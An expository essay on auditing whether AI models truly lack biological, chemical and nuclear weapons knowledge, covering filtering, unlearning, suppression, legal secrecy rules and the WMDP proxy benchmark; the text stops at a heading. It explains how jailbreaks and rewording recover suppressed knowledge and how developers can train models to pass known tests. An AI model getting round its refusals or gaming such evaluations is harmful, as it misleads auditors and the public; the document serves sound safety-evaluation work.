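# Handling hazardous information when auditing the removal of weapons-relevant knowledge from AI models

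## What the audit must show and why its test material is dangerous

Large language models learn from large collections of text, a small part of which is relevant to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Some AI developers try to build models that lack this knowledge, either by filtering the hazardous text out of the training data or by altering the model after training. Most frontier laboratories use at least basic filtering as part of their safety work, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). An audit tests whether the resulting model actually lacks the knowledge.

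To show that a model lacks a fact, an auditor has to know the fact, ask the model for it, and recognise it if it appears in the reply. The auditor therefore needs an organised collection of the information that the developer wanted the model to lack, and people who understand it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, lists this among the main obstacles to testing. Information about some weapons risks "may be closely guarded", and developers may have no experts who can judge it.

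### What it means for a model to lack knowledge

*Weapons-relevant knowledge* is information that would materially help someone make or use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. No one has a clear way to decide how much help counts as material. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the knowledge people need to make vaccines overlaps with what they would need for a biological weapon. So a developer who claims to have removed weapons-relevant knowledge has to specify first which knowledge the model should have lost and which it should have kept.

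The test material poses an *information hazard*. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information could do harm or help someone do it. Specifics such as a blueprint create a data hazard. A general idea can also be hazardous without specifics if a capable reader could work out the rest. Pointing at something potent creates an attention hazard, even when it is already public, because it narrows the search for someone who wants to do harm and has many avenues to explore. An audit that draws only on published papers can therefore still create an attention hazard.

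*Knowledge removal* means making a model lack certain knowledge. *Suppression* means stopping a model from expressing knowledge that is still stored in its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Developers remove knowledge in three main ways.

In *data filtering*, the developer scores each document for hazard, discards the high-scoring ones and trains the model on the rest. Sorting at this scale is imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its targets, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it removed over 8% of the training data.

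*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, often through extra training that makes the unwanted text less probable while preserving performance elsewhere. It avoids the cost of a new training run, but later training can rapidly undo it, and filtering withstands such training better (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026, *DETER*).

The newest approach uses a removable module. Roland and colleagues add a small component to the network for each sensitive field, including virology and nuclear physics, direct most of what the model learns from that field's text into it, and switch it off after training. Shilov and colleagues instead reserve some of the network's existing parameters for this purpose and set them to zero when training ends.

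Unlearning, at least, has a formal definition of success. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines unlearning as finding the *pᵤ* that minimises *D*(*pᵤ*, *p\**). Here *pᵤ* is the altered model's distribution over outputs, *p\** is that of a model retrained from scratch without the text to be forgotten, and *D* is some measure of the distance between the two. An auditor can't do much with this directly. Hardly anyone has *p\**, because producing it takes a whole training run. The definition also concerns only outputs, so Ren and colleagues can count as unlearning a method that adds guiding text to the prompt and leaves every weight unchanged. A model could therefore satisfy the definition with all of its weapons-relevant knowledge intact.

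### Why a refusal is not evidence of absence

Most chat models decline to help with weapons, but even a consistent refusal does not show that a model lacks the knowledge to help. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) summarises studies which found that DPO and RLHF, two standard ways of training a model towards preferred answers, fail to remove dangerous knowledge and only hide it through small changes to the weights. The knowledge comes back under jailbreaks (prompts that get round a safeguard) and sometimes by accident. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a model that has learned to decline a request will often comply once someone rewords it or adds text around it.

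A model can also be willing to answer a question without knowing the answer. DualChem, a test that Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre, has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad ends. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models. They got about half the questions right, and the best model got about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Somebody who counted only refusals would have learned very little about how much chemistry these models know.

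A wrong answer is better evidence of removal than a refusal, but it is still weak evidence, because some unlearning methods train the model on false answers. Ren and colleagues class this as suppression and report that many methods meant for removal may behave like suppression too. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest level of its scale, where the model does not reveal the knowledge under ordinary prompts but may retain it.

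Specialists can disagree about what a single technique does. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety paper that introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, says that unlearning removes such knowledge "altogether", and cites as evidence jailbreaks that failed against its method, CUT. Ren and colleagues place RMU, which replaced CUT, among the methods that control behaviour without removing the internal traces of the knowledge.

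Ren and colleagues think suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, and reserve the stricter demand of removal for cases such as privacy law. That seems right as long as the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and monitors how people use the model. It is no longer right when the weights are public or stolen, because whoever has them can retrain the model freely. A developer who has announced removal has also claimed more than suppression, so the audit has to test for removal.

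Testing whether knowledge is absent requires more sensitive material than testing refusals. To test refusals, an evaluator needs a list of alarming requests, which can be vague, and almost anyone can recognise a refusal. Testing for absence requires questions precise enough to have a right answer, an *answer key* for marking the replies, an expert who can judge a near miss, and a version of the model with its refusals switched off. The evaluator also needs hazardous text for a *relearning test*, which involves training the model further to see how easily the removed knowledge comes back.

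### A claim that an audit would examine

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, August 2025). They tried six ways of detecting it and chose a small language model that they had tuned to label documents as harmful or harmless. Then they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on all the data and one on the filtered data, adding to the filtered set so that both sets had the same number of examples.

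They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the Center for AI Safety's benchmark. These are *proxy questions*: they ask about knowledge close to the hazardous kind but safe enough to share. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an error of 0.4 points either way. Since blind guessing scores 25%, Chen and colleagues compared the margins above guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

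The filtered model kept two thirds of the margin, hence the reported "33% relative" reduction. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

The experiment is careful and the effect looks real, but the filter fell far short of removing the knowledge. If we assume, as a simplification, that a model either has the answer or guesses among four options, the unfiltered model could answer about 12 questions in every 100 without guessing, and the filtered one about 8. Both figures are low, which leaves little room to measure how well any filter works.

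An auditor would also want new questions, because Chen and colleagues used WMDP scores both to choose among their filters and to report the result. They had also used WMDP questions to generate the harmful documents on which they tested their classifiers. The classifier that did best on that test slightly raised the trained model's score on the harmful questions when it was added as a second filtering stage, so a developer's figures for the accuracy of its filter can't replace a test of the model. Chen and colleagues left to future work how much of the reduction further training or prompting could reverse.

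The project generated hazardous material before any outsider asked to check it. The team had no labelled documents for testing its classifiers, so it used a version of Claude without refusals to write harmful ones. It also compiled a list of names that warrant extra caution. For one of the six methods, it trained a "canary model" on harmful text, reasoning that a document this model predicts unusually well is probably harmful too.

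### One audit from start to finish

Outside the developer, the likeliest evaluators are government bodies:

- NNSA, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, is part of the Department of Energy.
- AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which went by the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025.
- CAISI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026; NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its remit as unclassified evaluations, with biosecurity and chemical weapons among the subjects.

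Fennick, an invented developer, has filtered its training data and announces that its new model contains no knowledge of how to make tarrowine, an invented poison. Fennick has also trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data for comparison. An evaluator agrees to check the claim.

The evaluator's toxicologist writes 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and a colleague checks the answer key. They try the questions on the twin first. If the twin can't answer them, the filtered model's failure would show nothing, since the questions might be faulty or the model too weak for the subject. If the twin gets 140 right and the filtered model gets 58, close to the 50 expected from guessing, the result is encouraging. The evaluator then asks for free-text answers with refusals off, and the toxicologist reads the transcripts, because a reply that is wrong as a whole may contain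 one correct and useful step. For the relearning test, the evaluator trains a copy of the filtered model on text about tarrowine and records how much text it takes to catch up with the twin. The final verdict might be that Fennick removed four topics out of five.

| Item | Who holds it | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the filtered model | Fennick | Fennick loses its main asset, and the thief can retrain the model with nobody watching |
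| Discarded documents | Fennick | A library on tarrowine, already sorted from everything else |
| Unfiltered twin | Fennick | A model that can explain tarrowine, perhaps without refusals |
| Questions | Evaluator | Readers see which points the experts think decisive; Fennick could train its next model to pass |
| Answer key | Evaluator | Correct answers that experts have checked |
| Transcripts | Evaluator, and Fennick if the model runs on its machines | Any correct answers, with the expert's marks to confirm them |
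| Retraining text | Evaluator | A short course in the subject |
| Retrained model | Whoever ran the relearning test | A model that has learned the missing subject again |
| Verdict | Evaluator and Fennick, perhaps the public | Attackers learn which model, and which topic, is worth their effort |

The answer key is probably the most dangerous of the documents for its length. Much of its content may already be published, but someone reading scattered sources can't tell which are right, and with the key they could. Disclosing the questions is less dangerous, and part of the harm is to the test itself. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the company held DualChem's data back. Once Fennick's engineers have seen the 200 questions, a good score from the next model is only weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge has been removed.

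If Fennick had used a removable module instead of filtering, the list would also include that module. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module's contribution back up from zero to one restored the capability to the level of an ordinary model. A detached tarrowine module is therefore about as sensitive as the twin, and much easier to steal along with the weights it belongs to.

A verdict can help an attacker even though it contains no chemistry. An attacker who reads that removal succeeded on "four topics out of five" learns that one topic remains and, if the report names it, where to look. Withholding the name is only a partial solution. Bostrom observes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable, and a report that covers four topics in detail but omits the fifth gives an adversary reason to make that inference.

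## Legal limits on who may see nuclear, chemical and biological weapons information

US law restricts an answer key about nuclear weapons more tightly than one about biological or chemical weapons. Congress made information about nuclear weapons design secret by default, and this can include what a private company works out for itself. In biology and chemistry, most hazardous information is published science that anyone may read, and the law mainly restricts who may receive unpublished information. An evaluator can therefore test for biological knowledge in some depth using experts without security clearances, but needs cleared experts to test for nuclear weapons knowledge in the same depth.

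### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

*Restricted Data* is the US legal category for nuclear weapons information. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* applies it to "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data stay in the category unless the government removes them.

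Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because its definition depends only on subject matter, regardless of who produced the information or whether anyone has marked it as secret. An official has to decide to classify most other US government secrets. *AI "Born Secret"?*, a Princeton University analysis by Zhang and Henderson, interprets the doctrine as applying even to an undergraduate who works out a weapon design independently.

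The Department of Energy's own rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), similarly treats new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data as Restricted Data until the director of the Department's Office of Classification rules on it. The director considers, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help a terrorist or another state to get a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information. The Department also presumes that detailed weapon designs are secret and that basic physics, chemistry and mathematics are not, so an evaluator who writes university-level physics questions is unlikely to produce Restricted Data.

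The law is less clear about information that someone generates outside any government contract. Under the same rule, the Department "may" classify such information, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do so, in writing, and the Department must then announce that a decision exists. Requiring a decision seems hard to reconcile with the idea that the information is secret from the moment it is created. Developers would be unwise to rely on this ambiguity, because anyone who intends to publish material that potentially contains Restricted Data must first have the Department review it. This would apply to a developer that wanted to publish transcripts of its model discussing weapon design.

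In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) published a rule under which the regulation would expire five years after 13 July 2026, unless objections forced the department to withdraw the rule. The Secretary can extend the date, and the definition in the Act would remain in force even if the regulation expired.

With few exceptions, people may see Restricted Data only after investigators have reported on their "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Department of Energy has decided that access would not endanger national security. The Department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes two levels of clearance. The higher, Q, requires the kind of investigation that other agencies require for Top Secret, and the lower, L, requires the kind they require for Secret. The Department regards Restricted Data as more sensitive than other secrets of the same grade, so the levels don't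 match exactly. Secret Restricted Data requires a Q, and according to the NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear power, an L holder may see only Restricted Data marked Confidential, the lowest grade. An expert with an ordinary Secret clearance therefore might not be allowed to read a Secret nuclear answer key, even if they could read Secret military documents.

A *cleared evaluator* is an expert whom a government has authorised to see the classified information that a test needs. In the United States, a serious test of a model's nuclear knowledge will usually need someone who holds a Q clearance and has a reason to see the particular material. People with a current Top Secret clearance and an investigation less than five years old can get a Q clearance without a new investigation, so the pool extends beyond the Department of Energy's own staff, but it includes few AI engineers.

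### Whether a model's output can be Restricted Data

The definition of Restricted Data does not exclude machine-generated text. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them entirely from public sources.

Zhang and Henderson rely mainly on *United States v. Progressive*. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland, who had interviewed scientists and government employees, wrote an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop publication. It conceded that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it set out certain concepts together for the first time. A trial judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no appeal court ruled on the argument.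 Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the trial judge's preliminary order does not bind other courts.

They also apply the argument to the model itself. If a developer releases the weights and people can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights, or the part that holds the secrets, might be Restricted Data from the moment of training. If the developer keeps the weights private and can stop the model from revealing the secrets, perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data. On this view, a developer that publishes its weights would legally have to remove the secrets, while suppressing them would be enough for one that keeps its weights private.

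In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers text that people generate with a language model but probably does not cover the model's weights. They also regard classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it is published, which American courts seldom allow. Yet they treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for an agency that would classify such research. If they are right about the First Amendment, there is a stronger case for calling open weights Restricted Data than for calling a single answer that, even though the answer is what most people would recognise as a secret.

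A model trained only on public information might still be able to produce nuclear secrets by combining what was in its training data, as people have done from public sources. Morland's article is one example. Another is the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work. These cases are a fair reply to a doubt raised by Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has said that a system that screens conversations with Claude for nuclear content is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

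Whether someone would go to prison for disclosing Restricted Data depends on their state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses such data intending to injure the United States or give another country an advantage can get a life sentence. A person who only had reason to believe the data would be used that way can get up to ten years. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer which had publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models would find it hard to deny having had reason to believe this. That would be unfortunate, since it would make publishing a frank risk assessment legally dangerous.

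Officials and contractors, including former ones, face a further offence under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*. They commit it if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person and knew or had reason to believe that the data was Restricted Data and the person was unauthorised, even if they didn't intend to injure anyone. The penalty is small, a fine of at most $12,500 according to FindLaw's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, but this offence fits the ordinary work of an audit much better than the other one, because an official who tells a developer's engineer too much is unlikely to want to hurt the country.

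### How marking an answer correct can disclose a secret

Restricted Data stays classified even after it is leaked or published, unless the Department of Energy decides otherwise. Web pages that repeat it may end up in a model's training data. Under the Department's "no comment" policy, officials who come across the information must not confirm it or add to it.

The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a comment broadly to include any activity that would allow an uncleared person to find classified information, or to confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. Writing on an article that a certain paragraph is accurate counts as a comment, but reading an unmarked article does not.

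Suppose Fennick, the invented developer, asks an official with a Q clearance to grade its model's answers to some nuclear questions, including which of four metals goes into a quillet, an invented weapon part.

1. The model answers "the second metal". All four answers appear on public websites, and Fennick's engineer, who has no clearance, can't tell which is right.
2. The official knows the true answer from classified work and puts a tick beside the model's reply.
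3. The engineer reads the tick and now knows what a quillet contains. The official has not written down a single technical fact.
4. The transcript needs a classification review, because the tick has turned an unreliable claim into a reliable one. The engineer has already read it.

If the engineer thought the four metals equally likely, a tick reduces four possibilities to one, which reveals log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. A cross reveals less, log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits, but crosses against three different answers also identify the metal.

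An official can give information away by declining to mark the dangerous questions. If the official marks nineteen answers and says "no comment" to the twentieth, the engineer can guess why. The Department warns about this and suggests that officials decline to discuss the whole type of information. That works well enough at a press conference, but not in an audit where the official's job is to say which answers are right.

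Reporting only a total score reveals much less about each question. But if Fennick can submit its answers repeatedly, it can change one answer at a time and see whether the total changes. The official therefore has to limit both the number of attempts and the detail of the results, or deal only with Fennick staff who have their own clearances.

A chatbot's private transcript may not count as "open literature" under the bulletin, since the Department had publications and presentations in mind. I don't expect that to help the official much.

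 The offence of disclosure covers telling an unauthorised person, wherever the text under discussion came from.

The policy also limits the help officials can give with data filtering. Under the bulletin, they may collect public documents on a broad subject such as nuclear weapons, but they must not compile a collection of only those that contain classified information. A cleared expert who gave Fennick a list of web pages to delete from its training data would reveal which pages contain real secrets. NNSA has nonetheless worked with Anthropic to assess its Claude models.

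### Biology, chemistry and export controls

Biology and chemistry have no counterpart to Restricted Data. The US government can classify information about biological and chemical weapons under Executive Order 13526, the general order on national security secrets, but only if it owns, produced or controls the information, so an article by a university virologist falls outside the order. The federal rules on dangerous pathogens require a license to possess the organisms but let anyone read about them. An evaluator can therefore write a demanding test from the scientific literature and hire the best experts, whether or not they have security clearances.

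Export controls are the main legal constraint on what remains. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods with both civilian and military uses, including listed pathogens, toxins and chemical precursors. They also cover "technology", which here means information required to develop or produce the listed items. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items and related technical data. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that frontier models can probably generate information that both sets of rules control, and that a foreign user may need only a web interface to get it.

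The Commerce rules don't cover published information, meaning information the public can get and share without restriction, for example from a library, a journal or an open website. A separate exclusion covers fundamental research whose results scientists ordinarily share. Questions drawn from papers should therefore be safe to circulate under these rules, though the Center for AI Safety still had its WMDP questions reviewed for export compliance.

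The exclusion for published information is least useful for the best tests. Experts have unpublished know-how, such as why a procedure tends to fail and what to change when it does. Evaluators learn more from questions about this know-how than from questions about textbook facts, but the answers are more likely to be controlled technology.

Under both sets of rules, releasing controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Under the Commerce rules, a conversation or a look at a screen counts as a release if it reveals the technology. The rules treat the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. If Fennick's toxicologist in Boston shows an unpublished production method to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa, she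 may need the same licence as she would to email it to Brazil. The licence requirement depends on the technology and the country.

Under the Commerce rules, someone who is free to publish unclassified technology can generally put it on an open website, after which the rules no longer apply to it, but may need a licence to send it privately to one foreign colleague. Export controls can therefore still apply to an answer key that an evaluator keeps secret because it is an information hazard, which means more paperwork than if the evaluator had published it.

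### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

A document can be secret even when every fact in it is public. The Code of Federal Regulations describes two ways this can happen with nuclear information. In classification by association, two or more unclassified facts combined in a particular way make a classified statement. For example, if one public report names a factory and another names the only weapon part it makes, a sentence joining the two might be secret. In classification by compilation, many similar pieces of information become sensitive because of their selection, arrangement or completeness.

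An answer key is in effect a compilation, because experts have selected everything in it. Under the rules for Restricted Data, officials may classify such a set as a whole, but they must then leave its individual parts unmarked. This makes it difficult to share a sample, because there are no markings to identify which questions are harmless.

Executive Order 13526 has a similar provision for other government secrets. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that they do not reveal separately and that meets the ordinary tests for secrecy. The order applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls, so a set of 200 virology questions might be classified if a government evaluator held it, while a company that had written the same questions for itself could keep them on an ordinary laptop.

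"Controlled unclassified information", which US agencies must protect, falls between those two cases. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees how the government handles such material, has asked agencies to update their policies on classified and controlled information to cover AI. A government answer key in biology could plausibly fall into this middle category. No comparable rule requires a private developer to protect its own key or the collection of hazardous documents that its filter has discarded. Much of the protection for biological and chemical information is voluntary.

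### Auditors from other countries

A model sold worldwide might call for an international audit, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 would complicate the nuclear part. Under Article I, the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any other state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The article does not mention information, but a correct answer key on weapon design would be assistance on any natural reading. The United States could not safely give one to a Norwegian or Japanese auditor, however trustworthy. Sharing only the verdict that a model had passed would be much easier to defend.

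This part of Article I does not stop one nuclear-weapon state from sharing information with another. US law is stricter. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* forbids exchanging Restricted Data with another nation except for listed purposes and under a formal agreement. The purposes include defence planning, assessing what potential enemies can do with atomic weapons, improving the weapons of an ally that has already made substantial progress, and verifying a treaty. Testing a commercial AI model is not a listed purpose. Officials might justify it as part of assessing enemies, or as treaty verification if states ever agreed on a treaty about what information models may contain, but either justification would require a loose reading of the Act.

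The biological and chemical weapons conventions also forbid helping others to get such weapons. The ban applies equally to every member, and no group of states may lawfully keep the weapons and the secrets of making them. A multinational team is therefore much more practical in those fields than in the nuclear field, especially since so much of the science is already published.

AISI is better placed than most foreign evaluators to see US nuclear weapons information. The United Kingdom is a nuclear-weapon state, and since 1958 it has had a Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States under which the two exchange such information. A British official still needs the right clearance and a purpose that the agreement covers.

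The UK's own secrecy laws depend more on who discloses the information and what they know. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, civil servants and government contractors commit an offence if they make a damaging disclosure of defence information without authority. This would cover AISI's staff. The Atomic Energy Act 1946 applies to anyone, and restricts passing on information that the person knows describes plant for producing or using atomic energy. In 2001 Parliament added an offence of disclosing information that might prejudice the security of nuclear sites or material, and gave ministers power to restrict disclosures about uranium enrichment. None of these laws makes all nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it is created.

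British export controls, like American ones, exempt technology in the public domain, but they have no general equivalent of the deemed export. They apply mainly when technology leaves the country, though they also cover transfers within Britain if the sender knows the technology may be used for weapons of mass destruction abroad. A toxicologist in London could usually show a Brazilian colleague an unpublished method without a licence, whereas a toxicologist in Boston might need one. The British government instead uses its Academic Technology Approval Scheme to vet many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they start work.

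## Writing test questions that do not reveal weapons information

An evaluator who has to keep the real questions secret can instead ask proxy questions, which test related but less sensitive knowledge. A proxy question is useful if a model that can't answer it also lacks the related hazardous knowledge. If this held reliably, auditors could check removal with questions that anyone may read, and few auditors would need a security clearance or an export licence. The best-known attempt at this is the 2024 Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Chen and colleagues used at Anthropic to test their filter.

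### How experts built the WMDP benchmark

The Center for AI Safety and its partners wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The work cost more than $200,000, or about $55 a question. None of the three parts covers nuclear or radiological weapons.

Academics and technical consultants based the questions on threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would go through. In chemistry, for instance, the stages run from obtaining materials to deploying the weapon. The questions cover what someone would need to know at each stage.

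"The WMDP Benchmark" sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard, coloured green, yellow and red. Green is textbook science, such as the function of mitochondria, which a model should keep. Red is knowledge of the weapon itself. Yellow is the specialist knowledge in between, and every WMDP question tests knowledge at this level. The plan was to measure and remove the yellow knowledge, which was expected to remove the red knowledge too.

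A yellow question can relate to red knowledge as a precursor, a neighbour or a component. A precursor is something people have to learn before the red knowledge. A neighbour belongs to the same topic but leaves out the sensitive part. In chemistry, where questions on one topic vary widely in hazard, the writers looked for questions close to the boundary with red knowledge. A component is one of several pieces an attacker would have to combine. Among components with both good and bad uses, the writers preferred those with mainly offensive uses. They also left out most defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety, because removing it from a model would hurt the people it protects.

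At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Experts also flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the writers dropped these immediately. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those subjects for sensitivity alone. Outside lawyers then helped assess the whole set against the two main US export control regimes.

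The experts left out some subjects because they thought a public benchmark could not safely list every area of biology with dangerous uses. They also left out how an attacker might release a potential pandemic agent. Both decisions were sensible, but they mean the benchmark doesn't cover the subjects that worried the experts most. A developer who uses WMDP to define what to remove will get no guidance on those subjects, and a test made from WMDP won't reveal the omission.

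### The 122 withheld questions

The Center kept 122 of the biology questions that its reviewers had judged too sensitive to publish, and used them to test whether the public questions were good proxies. Its researchers altered several models with RMU, their unlearning method, and compared the results on the public and withheld questions. The proxies would be adequate if removing the knowledge needed for the public questions also removed the knowledge needed for the withheld ones.

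RMU retrains a few layers of the network with two aims. When the model reads hazardous text, the training pushes its internal activations towards a large random vector, which later layers can't make sense of. When the model reads ordinary text, the training keeps the activations close to what they were. The quantity that the training minimises is

*L* = *L*(forget) + *α* · *L*(retain),

where *α* sets how much weight ordinary text gets. The table gives scores before and after RMU, as percentages. Guessing would earn 25. The last three columns come from MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge.

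| Model | WMDP biology | Virology | College biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The paper shows the scores on the withheld questions only in a chart, and its text describes accuracy on the two sets as similar. It concludes that WMDP is a "reasonable proxy measurement" for hazardous knowledge. The Center for AI Safety made a stronger claim in its announcement, writing that unlearning the public material "successfully removes" the model's knowledge of the withheld questions too.

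This is the main evidence that proxies can stand in for actual hazardous knowledge, and it deserves some weight because RMU did not use the questions themselves. The researchers also checked whether the altered models held knowledge they did not express. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The probe did only slightly better than guessing.

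But with only 122 questions, a score of about 30% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 8 points, compared with 2.5 points on the public biology set. A model that had kept one hazardous fact in ten, or about twelve in total, and guessed the rest would average 32.5%. A test of this size could easily fail to distinguish that model from one that had kept none, and the twelve facts could matter a great deal if they were among the most useful for making a weapon.

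The withheld questions were also closely related to the public ones. The same people wrote both sets from the same threat models, and reviewers then chose which questions to withhold. RMU's unlearning text included the scientific papers that the writers had used for the public biology questions. If some withheld questions also came from those papers, the test shows that RMU worked on material it targeted, but it is weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge from other sources.

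The virology column shows that RMU reduced Zephyr and Yi to chance on ordinary academic virology, a loss the researchers had wanted to avoid and acknowledged as a fault. A model that fails on everything resembling virology will also fail hazardous virology questions, so the result is partly due to RMU's imprecision. A more precise method that preserved neighbouring knowledge, as developers would like, might also preserve more of the knowledge tested by the withheld questions. The agreement between public and withheld scores under RMU therefore can't be assumed to hold for data filtering or a removable module. Somebody would have to repeat the comparison for each method, using a set of sensitive questions. Proxies can reduce the number of people who handle such questions, but someone still has to hold a set to check the proxies against.

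This check would be harder to arrange in the nuclear field. The public questions could come from university-level physics, but the withheld ones would probably be Restricted Data, so only cleared evaluators could run the comparison.

### A model that fails every question and knows the secret

Suppose that the Pellam Street bakery, an invented business, sells a ginger loaf with a secret recipe. The baker replaces a third of the butter with pear purée and rests the batter for nineteen hours. Fennick, the invented developer, announces that its new model doesn't know the recipe. The evaluator doesn't want to spread the secret by asking about it, so she writes 40 proxy questions with four options each. They include:

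- a precursor: what does baking soda need in order to make a cake rise? (An acid.)
- a neighbour: which spice does the bakery put in its published shortbread recipe? (Cardamom.)
- a component: why do cooks poach hard pears before puréeing them? (To soften them.)

The component question already reveals a little, because a rival who learns that the test concerns the ginger loaf will start to wonder about pears.

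Fennick's filter had discarded cookery pages, food chemistry and everything the bakery had published, but it let through a customer's long letter about a wedding, which looked like gossip. In one sentence, the customer mentions that the loaf is a third pear and that the batter sits for nineteen hours. Dozens of websites had copied the letter, and the model memorised it.

The model answers 10 of the 40 proxy questions correctly, the score expected from guessing. But when asked what is unusual about the Pellam Street loaf, it repeats the sentence about pears.

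Proxy questions about basic science can fail to show whether a model still has hazardous knowledge, because that knowledge may not depend on the basics. A test of the basics is a fair guide to what a student knows, since students learn them first, but a language model learns whatever its training text repeats, in no particular order. It can memorise a quantity or an ingredient without understanding what it is for. Some hazardous knowledge is probably short, specific and easy to repeat without any of the science around it.

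Failing a proxy test is better evidence that a model can't guide a beginner through a whole project than that it can't give an expert one missing piece. A person who has never baked could do little with one stray sentence, because they would also need to know about flour, ovens and raising agents, which Fennick's model can't explain. That is a good defence of the proxies where novices are concerned, but a professional baker would need only the sentence.

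Even a beginner could make up for some of the removed knowledge by giving the model a textbook. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology related to the WMDP benchmark out of the text they used to train models. The models did well on questions about the missing biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

### When developers remove what the test measures

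Fennick got its misleading result without cheating. The risk is greater when the developer knows what the proxies cover, because it can then remove the proxies and little else, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. People who build removal methods use the Center's collection of biology papers, which researchers must register to download, as a convenient definition of hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues took their filter's list of suspicious words from its 24,453 documents, then measured the result with WMDP questions. RMU's unlearning text came from the same collection, and Chen and colleagues used WMDP to choose between filters, so in all three cases the removal and the test share an origin.

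The effect on an auditor's conclusions can be large. As a hypothetical example, suppose the auditor initially thinks a hazardous fact is equally likely to have been removed from the model or to remain in it. A model without the fact fails the proxy test 95% of the time.

- If the developer worked without reference to the proxies, a model that still had the fact might fail only 10% of the time. A failed test then makes the odds of removal 95 to 10, a probability of about 90%.
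- If the developer removed the papers behind the proxy questions, a model that still had the fact might fail 80% of the time. The odds are 95 to 80, or about 54%, and the auditor has learned almost nothing.

Both cases could produce the same score, so an auditor who sees only the score can't tell them apart and needs to ask how the developer chose what to remove.

The evaluator can fix this by writing new proxy questions from different papers after the developer has finished removing the knowledge. She can keep them private, as AISI does with its own questions, or let the developer run the test with hashed answer keys, which can confirm an answer without displaying it. At WMDP's price, 200 new questions would cost about $11,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a model.

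### Answers a model can guess

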